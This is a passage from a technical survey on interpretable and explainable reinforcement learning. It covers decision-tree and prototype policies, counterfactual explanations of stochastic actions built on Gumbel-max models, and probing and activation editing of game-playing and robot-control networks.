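Marton and colleagues measured the gap between the trained policy and the readable one in standard deviations. It was about 3.1 for soft trees converted to crisp ones, 2.5 to 3.4 for trees distilled from networks, and almost zero for SYMPOL. On the pendulum task, SYMPOL scored −323, close to the soft tree's −310. In lunar landing, it beat the other trees with −57, but a neural network scored 241. SYMPOL avoids the loss from conversion by training the crisp tree directly, but using a small tree still limits its performance.

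SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, and one revealed a flaw in what the agent had learned. The agent had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal that was always in the same corner. According to its tree, it had learned only to keep an empty space on its left and not to step into lava. The agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava, and retraining it with random positions fixed this.

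For continuous actions, each SYMPOL leaf stores the mean of a normal distribution. Each part of the action, such as steering, has its own learned standard deviation, which is the same in every leaf. This gives the reader little to remember, but the policy can't be more random in some situations than in others.

*Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) instead keeps splits that combine several inputs. On lunar landing, its tree needed 32 leaves, while VIPER needed more than 1,300 to get close to the same score. But each split can test a weighted sum of eight inputs, so counting leaves makes the tree look easier to read than it is.

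### Growing a tree from policy gradients

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid taking gradients through the tree at all. Their algorithm, decision tree policy optimisation (DTPO), uses policy gradients to work out what the action probabilities should become, then fits an ordinary tree to the result:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
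2. Act with the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken, with the help of a neural network that predicts returns.
3. For each step, shift the current probabilities along the policy gradient to get target probabilities.
4. Fit a new regression tree, a tree with numbers in its leaves, that predicts the targets from the observations. Keep it if it improves the policy-gradient objective.
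5. Every ten rounds, determinise a copy of the tree and test it.
6. After 1,500 rounds, return the best determinised copy.

Suppose the car has its usual probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and at one step it steers right with an estimated advantage of 1. With the researchers' learning rate of 1 and only this step's gradient, the log probabilities change by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. A softmax turns the results into targets of 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09.

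Steps with the obstacle on the left tend to have targets that favour steering right, and vice versa. A single leaf can store only the average of these targets, which fits neither group well. The tree-fitting algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the squared error, so it tends to split on which side the obstacle is on.

DTPO builds a new tree in every round, so it can undo a bad early split. But the old tree affects the new one only through the latest batch of targets, so with small batches the policy would lose what it had learned in earlier rounds.

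The policy is random only during training, and the finished version is deterministic. Testing determinised copies during the search is safer than determinising only the last tree, because the search can reject trees that depend on their randomness. Determinisation rules out a random policy even where that would be the best a small tree can do, but it makes the trees shorter. If two neighbouring leaves steer left with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95, both become "left", and the algorithm can merge them.

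Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, allowing each tree at most 16 leaves. VIPER had the higher average score on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though several differences were small and each average covered only three training runs. Here are some of the largest differences, along with results for two neural networks, a deep Q-network (DQN) and one trained by PPO:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN | PPO |
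|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Navigation in 3D | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

VIPER imitates a DQN, so it fails when the DQN fails, as in 3D navigation. DTPO tends to do well where PPO does, except on the pendulum. PPO's network did very well there, so DTPO's poor result comes from the way it builds small trees, not from policy gradients in general. In four of the 17 tasks, one of the trees beat both networks, though never by much.

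The number of leaves needed depends on the task. Four were enough to balance a pole almost perfectly, and the resulting policy is easy to describe. For example, when the pole leans and turns to the same side, the cart moves to that side. Swinging the pole up from a hanging position took at least 64 leaves, too many for most people to take in at once.

### Blending experts for continuous actions

A robot's joints need continuous commands, such as how much force to apply. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, describe a policy as a short list of prototypes. Each prototype is a state that the robot has actually visited, paired with an action. For the current state s, prototype i has the weight

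wᵢ = cᵢ · exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²)

where sᵢ is the prototype's state, cᵢ is its learned importance, and τ controls how quickly its influence falls with distance. The policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean

μ(s) = Σ wᵢaᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where aᵢ is the prototype's action. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero, which takes over when the current state isn't close to any prototype. This also tells a reader when the robot is in unfamiliar territory.

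The paper calls this a mixture of experts, but the policy blends the experts' actions and adds noise rather than picking one expert at random. Suppose the car has a prototype for an obstacle on the right, with a steering action of −0.8 (left), and one for an obstacle on the left, with +0.8 (right). An obstacle near the middle might give them weights of 6 and 3, which become shares of 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 left for the default. The mean action is then 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24. This is a dangerously gentle turn, like the one a program learns by averaging an oracle's actions, whereas a policy that followed one randomly drawn prototype would swerve.

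The amount of noise is the same in every state, so a reader can't use it to find where the policy is uncertain. The weights are more useful for this. If two prototypes with opposite actions both have large weights, the reader has reason to doubt the blended action.

A simulated four-legged robot with 28 inputs learned to walk with only ten prototypes. Its policy had 378 learned parameters, compared with 6,544 for the neural network. With the smallest number of prototypes, the policies did worse than both neural baselines, PPO and the related method TRPO, on all seven simulated walking tasks. With the largest number, they beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. One of the two-legged robots never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

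For a one-legged hopping robot, three of the ten prototypes explained most of the movement. One pushed off, one turned the ankle and one handled the landing. The researchers picked out these three by hand, and a robot trained with so few from the start couldn't hop along. When gradient descent chose the prototypes instead, performance was often better, but some prototypes had the robot's limbs passing through each other, and nobody could relate them to how the robot moved.

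### Copying probabilities instead of actions

Distillation can also produce a readable stochastic policy if the student copies the network's probabilities, as the weighted sums of Dispoto and colleagues do by reducing squared differences. Another common way to compare the network's probabilities p with the student's q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

which is zero only when they match. If the student always steers left, D is infinite, because it rules out actions that the network sometimes takes.

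For a tree, the best probabilities for a leaf under this measure are the average of the network's probabilities in the states that reach it. Suppose two states reach the same leaf:

| State | Left | Right | Brake | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle far ahead | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Left |
| Obstacle close | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Left |
| Leaf average | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Left |

A student tree trained on the probabilities may add a split on distance, because braking becomes four times as likely when the obstacle is close. If the tree is trained only on the most probable action, that split would not improve its predictions, since the label is "left" in both cases. The student then loses the split as well as the probabilities, and nobody can recover the split from the finished tree.

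Sampled actions can replace the probabilities, but they require more data. Estimating a probability of 0.3 to within roughly 5 percentage points takes about 100 visits to a leaf, while the network outputs the exact probability on the first visit.

Much recent work still distils actions. Ringer and Tokic build their trees from pairs of states and actions. *ReShap* also records one action per state. In both of its Atari games, a network trained with A2C took the same action in every recorded state, so every readable copy matched it trivially. If the network's probabilities varied between states but the same action was always the most likely, the recorded actions would not show that variation.

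A student can output probabilities that have little to do with the network's randomness. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, a logistic regression from *ReShap* gives action 6 a probability of 0.65 and action 0 a probability of 0.23. When a regression is trained on the network's most probable action in each state, its probabilities reflect how well it can separate the actions, not how often the network would choose each one.

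*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues) distils policies into rules, using information about which actions are equally good. A label such as "left or right" records a tie but gives no probabilities. That is enough when the choice doesn't matter, but the penalty taker needs the probabilities too.

### Which of these methods work from images?

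Few of these methods have been tested on images. Vos and Verwer chose tasks with informative inputs and left out images, whose inputs are individual pixels. Silva and colleagues replaced the StarCraft II screen with 37 numbers. POETREE uses clinical records. Akrour and colleagues left images to future work because their method depends on distances between states, and distances between images can be misleading. Shifting a scene by a few pixels can change many pixel values without changing what the agent should do.

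Distillation has long worked for policies that take images as input. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) trained much smaller networks to match expert networks on Atari games, but the distilled policies were still neural networks. *ReShap* produces trees from Atari frames, and on Road Runner they reached 99% of the DQN's score and 103% of PPO's. However, the trees are deterministic and test unnamed features.

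iTRACE, from *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), comes closer to solving both problems. It learns a tree with named inputs from images and keeps action probabilities in the leaves:

1. A vision-language model looks at example images and proposes features, such as the skier's position and the positions of the next gate's poles.
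2. A segmentation model outlines the objects, and a language model writes code that computes the features from the outlines.
3. A small convolutional network learns to predict the code's output directly from images, which is about 20,000 times faster.
4. PPO trains a tree on these features, with one feature and a hard threshold at each split.

Each leaf has a short weighted sum of features for every action, and a softmax turns these sums into probabilities. A reader follows one path to a leaf, then computes the sums. If they are 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probabilities can change with the features, even within the same leaf. During training, the agent samples its actions from these probabilities.

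The researchers tested iTRACE on Atari Skiing, a grid world and a highway simulator. Its trees did better than ordinary networks given the same features and came close to a network that used the images directly. The process was not completely automatic, because the researchers rewrote slow code for features that need several frames, such as the skier's speed.

The small network was over 95% accurate on most yes-or-no features, measured against the output of the generated code. If the code confuses the skier with a decoration, the network can copy the mistake and still count as accurate. The segmentation model sometimes missed the skier in the example images, so a reader who sees "skier's position" in the tree can't be sure that the number always describes the skier.

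Making the finished trees deterministic and comparing their scores with those of the original trees would show whether the probabilities are still useful after training. If the scores stayed the same, people could read a simpler tree with one action in each leaf.

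## How can one explain an action that was drawn by chance?

Suppose a car sees an obstacle and steers left with probability 0.7 or right with probability 0.3. It steers right and scrapes a wall. Someone who asks for an explanation could mean any of three questions:

- Why did the policy give right a probability of 0.3?
- Why did the car steer right this time, when left was more likely?
- What does the car tend to do over a whole journey?

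A readable decision tree can explain why an action had a probability of 0.3, and so can a method that divides that probability among features of the image. Neither can explain why that action was drawn, because the same tree and image allowed both actions. They also don't show where a series of such decisions leads.

### Separating the draw from other kinds of chance

The draw may not be what caused the accident. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, separate the possibilities with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each quantity depends on its direct causes and its own noise term:

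- state = f₁(previous state, previous action, environment noise)
- observation = f₂(state, sensor noise)
- memory = f₃(previous memory, previous action, observation, memory noise)
- action = f₄(memory, policy noise)

Given all the noise values, the equations determine everything that happens. For the car, environment noise might be a gust of wind that pushed it into the wall. Sensor noise might be glare that made the gap on the right look wider and raised the probability of steering right. Policy noise is the random draw of the action. The repairs for these are, respectively, slower driving in wind, a better camera, and a policy that steers right less often.

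### Adding noise and taking the largest sum

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in this case if something had been different. For example, if the obstacle had been a little further left, the car's probabilities might have been 0.5 each. Would the car still have steered right, given the same luck?

To answer, one needs an equation for how luck produces an action. The most popular is the Gumbel-max model from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Each action a gets a noise value

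g_a = −log(−log u_a)

where u_a is a random number between 0 and 1. The action with the largest sum log π(a|s) + g_a wins. Over many draws, this reproduces the policy's probabilities exactly. The counterfactual keeps the noise and changes only the probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, actual image | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Noise (invented values) | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Sum | −0.16 | **0.30** |
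| Log probability, changed image | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Sum with the same noise | −0.49 | **0.81** |

Right comes out ahead both times. Any noise that put it ahead with the original image would also put it ahead with the changed one, because the change raises the log probability of right by 0.51 and lowers that of left by 0.34. Under this model, the car would certainly have steered right again.

Oberst and Sontag call the general property counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and a change turns the probabilities p into p′. Another outcome j could have replaced i only if

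p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

In the example, the ratio is 1.67 for right and 0.71 for left, so left could not have replaced right.

Usually nobody knows the actual noise values, but a program can generate many sets of noise, keep those that reproduce the observed action, and apply them to the new probabilities. If the car had steered left, this procedure would give a 71% chance of left again and a 29% chance of right.

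### Why data can't settle the answer

If the action were instead drawn again independently for the changed image, the car would have steered right with probability one half. A third possibility is that a single random number u between 0 and 1 determines the action for both images. With the actual image, the car steers right if u is below 0.3, and with the changed image, it steers right if u is above 0.5. No value of u satisfies both conditions, so a car that steered right with the actual image would certainly have steered left with the changed one.

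| Mechanism | Chance of right in the changed image, if the car had steered right | The same, if it had steered left | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Independent redraw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single number, opposite ranges | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

All three mechanisms also give steering right a probability of 0.3 in the actual image. Recordings can show how often the car steers right in each situation, but they cannot show what the same draw would have produced in both, so more recordings would not help tell the mechanisms apart.

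The case for stability rests on intuition. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the second occurs. The probabilities then change to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If a single random number picks from a list of the outcomes in this order, the counterfactual outcome is the third, even though the third became less likely and the second did not. Swapping the last two outcomes in the list makes it the fourth. Stability rules out the third outcome. Ruling it out seems reasonable, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't test such assumptions.

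*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) describes a mechanism that uses a matrix of Gumbel noise values instead of one value per outcome.

### Replaying the agent's own draw

A computer program draws the agent's action, so engineers can inspect the mechanism behind the draw, which they can't do for a gust of wind. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this with a language model, which repeatedly draws the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. They make these draws with Gumbel-max and save the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes only a few numbers per token. They can then change a character's name early in a story and generate the rest with the same noise.

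A driving agent could keep the same record. Anyone with the record could then check whether its software would have steered right again. Without a record, one has to infer the noise from the output, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does, and the answer's accuracy depends on the assumed mechanism. If the car's software picks from an ordered list, an answer based on Gumbel-max may be wrong.

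Even a correct replay can be a poor explanation. If the agent samples from an ordered list of three or more actions, reordering the list could change the counterfactual action without changing any of the probabilities. The answer would then depend on an arbitrary programming choice.

Replaying noise can also mislead when an action's label changes meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Gumbel-max favours option 2 again, although the agent's earlier choice was cautious. "Steer right" has the same problem if the obstacle is on the right of the road instead of the left.

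They solve this by describing each action with a category, such as cautious or bold, that keeps its meaning across situations. The method infers the noise behind the category, works out which category the agent would have chosen in the new situation, and picks an action that fits that category. It needs only samples of the agent's behaviour, not access to its network. But a person or another language model has to choose the categories, and a different choice can change the answer.

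### Which actions would have changed the outcome?

Most reinforcement learning research that uses Gumbel-max holds the environment's randomness fixed and changes the agent's actions. This can explain why an episode ended badly, but not why the agent acted as it did.

Oberst and Sontag used counterfactuals to check a policy for treating sepsis, learned from 1,000 simulated patients. Standard methods rated this policy higher than the one that had treated those patients, though it was much worse. The researchers looked at the 10% of patients who had died but who, according to the model, would have lived under the new policy. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no information about glucose or diabetes, so it predicted a quick recovery. The counterfactual was wrong, but it was specific enough for someone with the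 patient's chart to see the mistake.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative to an observed sequence of actions that changes at most k of them:

1. For each observed transition, sample noise values that would reproduce it.
2. Use them to estimate where every other state and action would have led at that moment.
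3. Work backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with at most c changes left.
4. Follow the best choices forwards from the start.

If a is the observed action and s′ is the next state, h is the larger of

R(s, a) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c)]

and the highest value, over all other actions b, of

R(s, b) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)]

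where R is the immediate reward and E is the average over the possible next states. Keeping the observed action costs nothing, while replacing it uses up one change. Several noise values can usually explain the same observation, so the best changes can differ from one imagined replay to the next.

The researchers applied this to 73 patients in therapy for depression, treating the topic of each session as the action. For most patients, changing up to three topics would have improved the expected outcome only slightly, but for one patient the improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes mainly replaced sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the time the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychology researcher from the original trial considered these changes sensible, but nobody can rerun the therapy to check whether they would have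 helped.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers that all possible mechanisms allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for this range. They apply them to transitions in the environment, but the arithmetic is the same for the car's draw. If an action had probability p and would have had probability p′ after the change, the chance of drawing it again lies between

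max(0, p + p′ − 1) / p and min(p, p′) / p

For p = 0.3 and p′ = 0.5, the range is 0 to 1, so without further assumptions we can infer nothing about the counterfactual draw from the observed one. If p′ were 0.9, the chance would be at least 0.67. If we assume stability, the chance in the first case is exactly 1.

Stability doesn't rule out every odd result. In one example from Lally and colleagues, the observed state can lead to outcomes 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and outcome 1 occurs. From a different state, outcome 0 has a probability of 0.4 and outcome 2 has 0.6. Gumbel-max gives counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, so outcome 2 has become more likely even though it could have happened the first time and didn't. They therefore add an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, under which seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual,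 and failing to see a possible outcome can't make it more likely. The counterfactual probabilities are then 0.4 and 0.6.

The bounds are less informative when the environment is more random. In a grid world where actions usually worked as intended, the average range was 0.08 wide with both assumptions. In a noisier version it was 0.55, so many counterfactual questions had no definite answer.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to environments whose probabilities are estimates. In one test, the true return of a policy was 333. Average bounds ran from 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, from 241 to 389 with a million, and from 249 to 387 with exact probabilities. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore came from the unknown mechanism, and more data can't reduce that part.

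The 2026 method also finds the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected return under every compatible model. In a grid world where the agent had walked into a fire, one change kept the agent out of the fire in most replays, but it never reached the goal. With two changes, it reached the goal in over 60% of replays. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were necessary because it covers only one of the possible mechanisms.

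These methods differ in which kind of chance they deal with:

| Work | Kind of chance | What changes in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Oberst and Sontag | Environment | The whole policy |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Environment | At most k actions |
| Lally and colleagues, 2025 | Environment | The policy |
| Lally and colleagues, 2026 | Environment, with estimated probabilities | As few actions as possible |
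| Chatzi and colleagues | The model's own draws | The prompt or earlier output |
| *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* | The model's own draws | The network |
| Pona and colleagues | The agent's own draw, by category of action | The situation or the network |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | Environment, sensors, memory and draws | The agents' actions |

### Changing the image

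If an agent's input is pixels, a counterfactual such as "had the obstacle been further to the left" has to be expressed as an image. The direct method is to search for the smallest change in the pixels that makes the network rank another action highest. But neural networks can react to changes too faint for people to see, so the search may return an image that looks identical to the original, which would not explain the action.

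A generative network can restrict the search to images that look like the game. In 2021, Olson, Khanna and colleagues used one to make small changes to Atari frames that would lead an agent to choose a different action (*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*). In a user study, non-experts in machine learning were better at identifying a flawed agent with these images than with similar frames from the real game or with no explanation.

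With a stochastic policy, the target has to be a probability, such as raising the probability of steering right from 0.3 to 0.5. "A different action" isn't a clear target, because the car already steers right 30% of the time without any change to the image. A series of images with the obstacle in different places would be more informative, since it would show how quickly the probability changes.

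An image can look realistic and still be impossible. Many Atari agents receive four frames at once, so moving the ball in only the latest frame gives it a speed it could never have. A generated Breakout frame might show a score that doesn't match the number of missing bricks.

There are two safer sources of images:

- **Recorded frames** certainly can occur, but the closest one that leads to different probabilities may differ from the original in several ways, and it's then unclear which difference mattered.
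- **Edited game states**, such as those Atrey and colleagues used to test saliency maps, let the game draw the image itself. The four frames will be consistent if the program runs the edited game for a few steps. The edited state may still be one that no sequence of moves could reach.

Even a perfect image gives only the new action probabilities. Determining which action the car would have taken also requires a record of the random draw or an assumption about how the draw works.

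### What the agent tends to do

Individual draws matter less to someone who wants to know how an agent usually behaves. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir proposed in 2018, summarizes that behavior in a short film. It selects moments where the best and worst actions have very different expected returns, much as VIPER weights its training states. But each clip shows only one draw, so viewers who see the car steer right can't tell whether it does so 30% of the time or always. Several clips from the same starting point would be better.

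A policy graph shows the whole policy at once. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build one for a deterministic policy by merging similar states into nodes and labelling the arrows between nodes with probabilities:

1. Collect recorded transitions and discard those where the current policy would have acted differently.
2. Sort the remaining states by the action the policy takes.
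3. Within each group, measure how much every yes-or-no feature affects the expected return.
4. Split the group that has the most important feature, using that feature, and repeat until no feature matters much.
5. Count how often the agent moves from each group to each other group.

The importance of a feature is

(q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average expected returns without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with it. If an obstacle is close in a quarter of a group's states, and the average return is 4 there and 10 elsewhere, the importance is 6 × √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 2.6. The algorithm uses the size of this number and ignores its sign.

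Topin and Veloso tested the method on a task in which an agent makes items that require other items. The number of states ranged from 32 to about a billion, but the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items. With 10% of the states as data, the method correctly judged whether a feature was important over 93% of the time. When the agent's ingredients were used up unpredictably, forecasts of its actions became steadily less accurate further into the future.

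Expected return is an imperfect guide to which states belong together. For the perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player whose games all end in a draw, every position has the same expected return, so the algorithm would never split a group. The graph would show which squares the player uses but not when.

For stochastic policies, Topin and Veloso suggest only that each node could show the average probability of each action over its states. Steps 1 and 2 would also have to change, because there is no single action to compare with the recorded one in step 1, and the same state could end up in several groups in step 2.

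The averages can also hide what the policy does. Suppose a node contains equal numbers of states with the obstacle on the left and on the right, and the car always steers to the free side. The node would show 0.5 for each direction, the same as if the car chose a direction at random in every state. If the obstacle stays on the same side for two steps, the car steers the same way both times, but the graph would give steering the same way twice a probability of only one half.

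A graph for stochastic policies could instead keep splitting nodes until all the states in each one have similar action probabilities. A node showing 0.7 and 0.3 would then describe how the car acts in each of its states, but the graph would be larger.

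## What can be learned by looking inside the network?

A network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an image into a set of action probabilities. Researchers can record and change these numbers while the agent is running. The agent keeps its raw input and its random choices, so researchers don't have to supply a list of objects or use a simpler policy. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, has a short history with game-playing agents. Much of the recent work is on robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

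### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts something a person can name. Suppose two activations in the car's network are h = (1, 1), and a probe for the distance to the obstacle has weights w = (3, 4). The probe's estimate is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7 metres. Researchers fit the weights on recorded drives for which they know the true distance.

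An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. The pixels also contain the distance, and a large enough probe could compute it from them without the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 and caution that researchers still have to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information.

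Changing the activations is a stronger test. To make the probe read 10 metres with the smallest possible change, one adds

(10 − w·h) / ‖w‖² · w = 3/25 · (3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48)

If the car now brakes later, the network probably uses this direction to estimate distance. If the car's behavior doesn't change, the later layers may not use it. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues use linear probes and small changes of this kind to steer robots.

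A probe needs a concept to look for, but researchers can also start from the network and study what each part responds to. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fitted a decision tree to predict a neuron's response from named facts about the world. Each path through the tree describes a situation in which the neuron responds in a certain way. Their networks were compact. In large networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions that combine many neurons.

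### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent has to dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network to play it using PPO for about 2 billion steps. The network took a 64 × 64 pixel colour image as input and produced an estimate of the return and a probability for each of nine actions. The agent sampled its actions from these probabilities.

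The researchers used integrated gradients to divide the return estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. This method multiplies each activation by the average gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. If the output is a² and a = 3, the average gradient is 3, so the method gives 3 × 3 = 9, which is how much the output rises as a goes from 0 to 3. Using only the gradient at a = 3 is cruder and gives 3 × 6 = 18. They then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few features and looked at the image patches that activated each one most. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

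These features explained some odd moments. The estimated chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall resembled a coin. But an explanation of the return estimate may not explain the agent's behaviour, as the perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player showed. So the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, the edit replaces each list of activations a with

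a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) · v

before the next layer receives it. The edited agents then played 10,000 levels, and the table shows what caused them to fail.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
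| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly affected the hazard it was meant to affect, which is good evidence that the names were right. But the last row shows that the first edit was incomplete. An agent that can't detect buzzsaws at all fails far more often, so the network must have had another way of detecting them.

Hilton and colleagues also analysed some of the original agent's failures step by step. They usually found a reason, such as an enemy briefly hiding a buzzsaw from view. Often, though, the failure was also partly due to bad luck in sampling actions from the policy, which no feature can explain.

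Features were much easier to interpret when the agent had trained on many levels. Averaged over two training runs and two judges, 20% of features were interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and those trained on 100,000 completed about 99%. The researchers suggest that varied training forces a network to learn general features, which are also the ones people can recognise. They call this hypothesis "highly unproven", and the judgements of interpretability were subjective.

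### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines another agent that received images. During its training by reinforcement learning, cheese always lay near the top right corner of a random maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the one from the corner to the cheese, predicted its choice in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The choice therefore depends partly on the layout of the maze, even though it can look random.

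About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked through them and found 11 that were active wherever the cheese was. To test these channels, they overwrote them with activations from a different maze. The agent's most probable action at a junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's position.

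Changing just one of the network's 32,768 activations could redirect the agent. Setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner.

For a stochastic policy, success at redirecting is a matter of degree. Mini and colleagues measured it by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target,

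(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

The average was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. For a path of ten steps, this difference roughly doubles the chance of taking exactly that path, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent that had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game, plans its moves. The agent's input was an encoding of the board as 8 × 8 × 7 numbers, seven for each square, so the network didn't have to work out from pixels where the boxes were.

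Each of the network's three layers keeps a memory with 32 activations per square. One probe used these 32 activations to predict from which side the agent would next step onto the square, if ever. Another used them to predict in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes that received the raw board, so the network had done most of the computation behind the predictions. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

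To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the solution. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and they also added a direction that pointed along the long route. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Same, random direction | Route of a box | Same, random direction |
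|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of the same size often diverted the agent too, so the 56.2% success rate is less impressive than it looks. The results for the agent's own route are convincing in every layer.

Research on similar networks has explained parts of the mechanism. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan inside the network that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave the network more time to compute. Someone watching only its moves could easily have mistaken this for randomness. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the plan grows. Certain channels store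 the direction in which a box will move from each square, and the connections between them extend the route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with negative values marking obstacles.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot arm movements. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, then train it to copy recorded movements (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). All the policies in the table learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

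| Policy | How it produces an action | Where chance can enter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, π0-FAST | Action tokens | The draw of each token |
| π0.5, SmolVLA | Flow matching | The starting noise |
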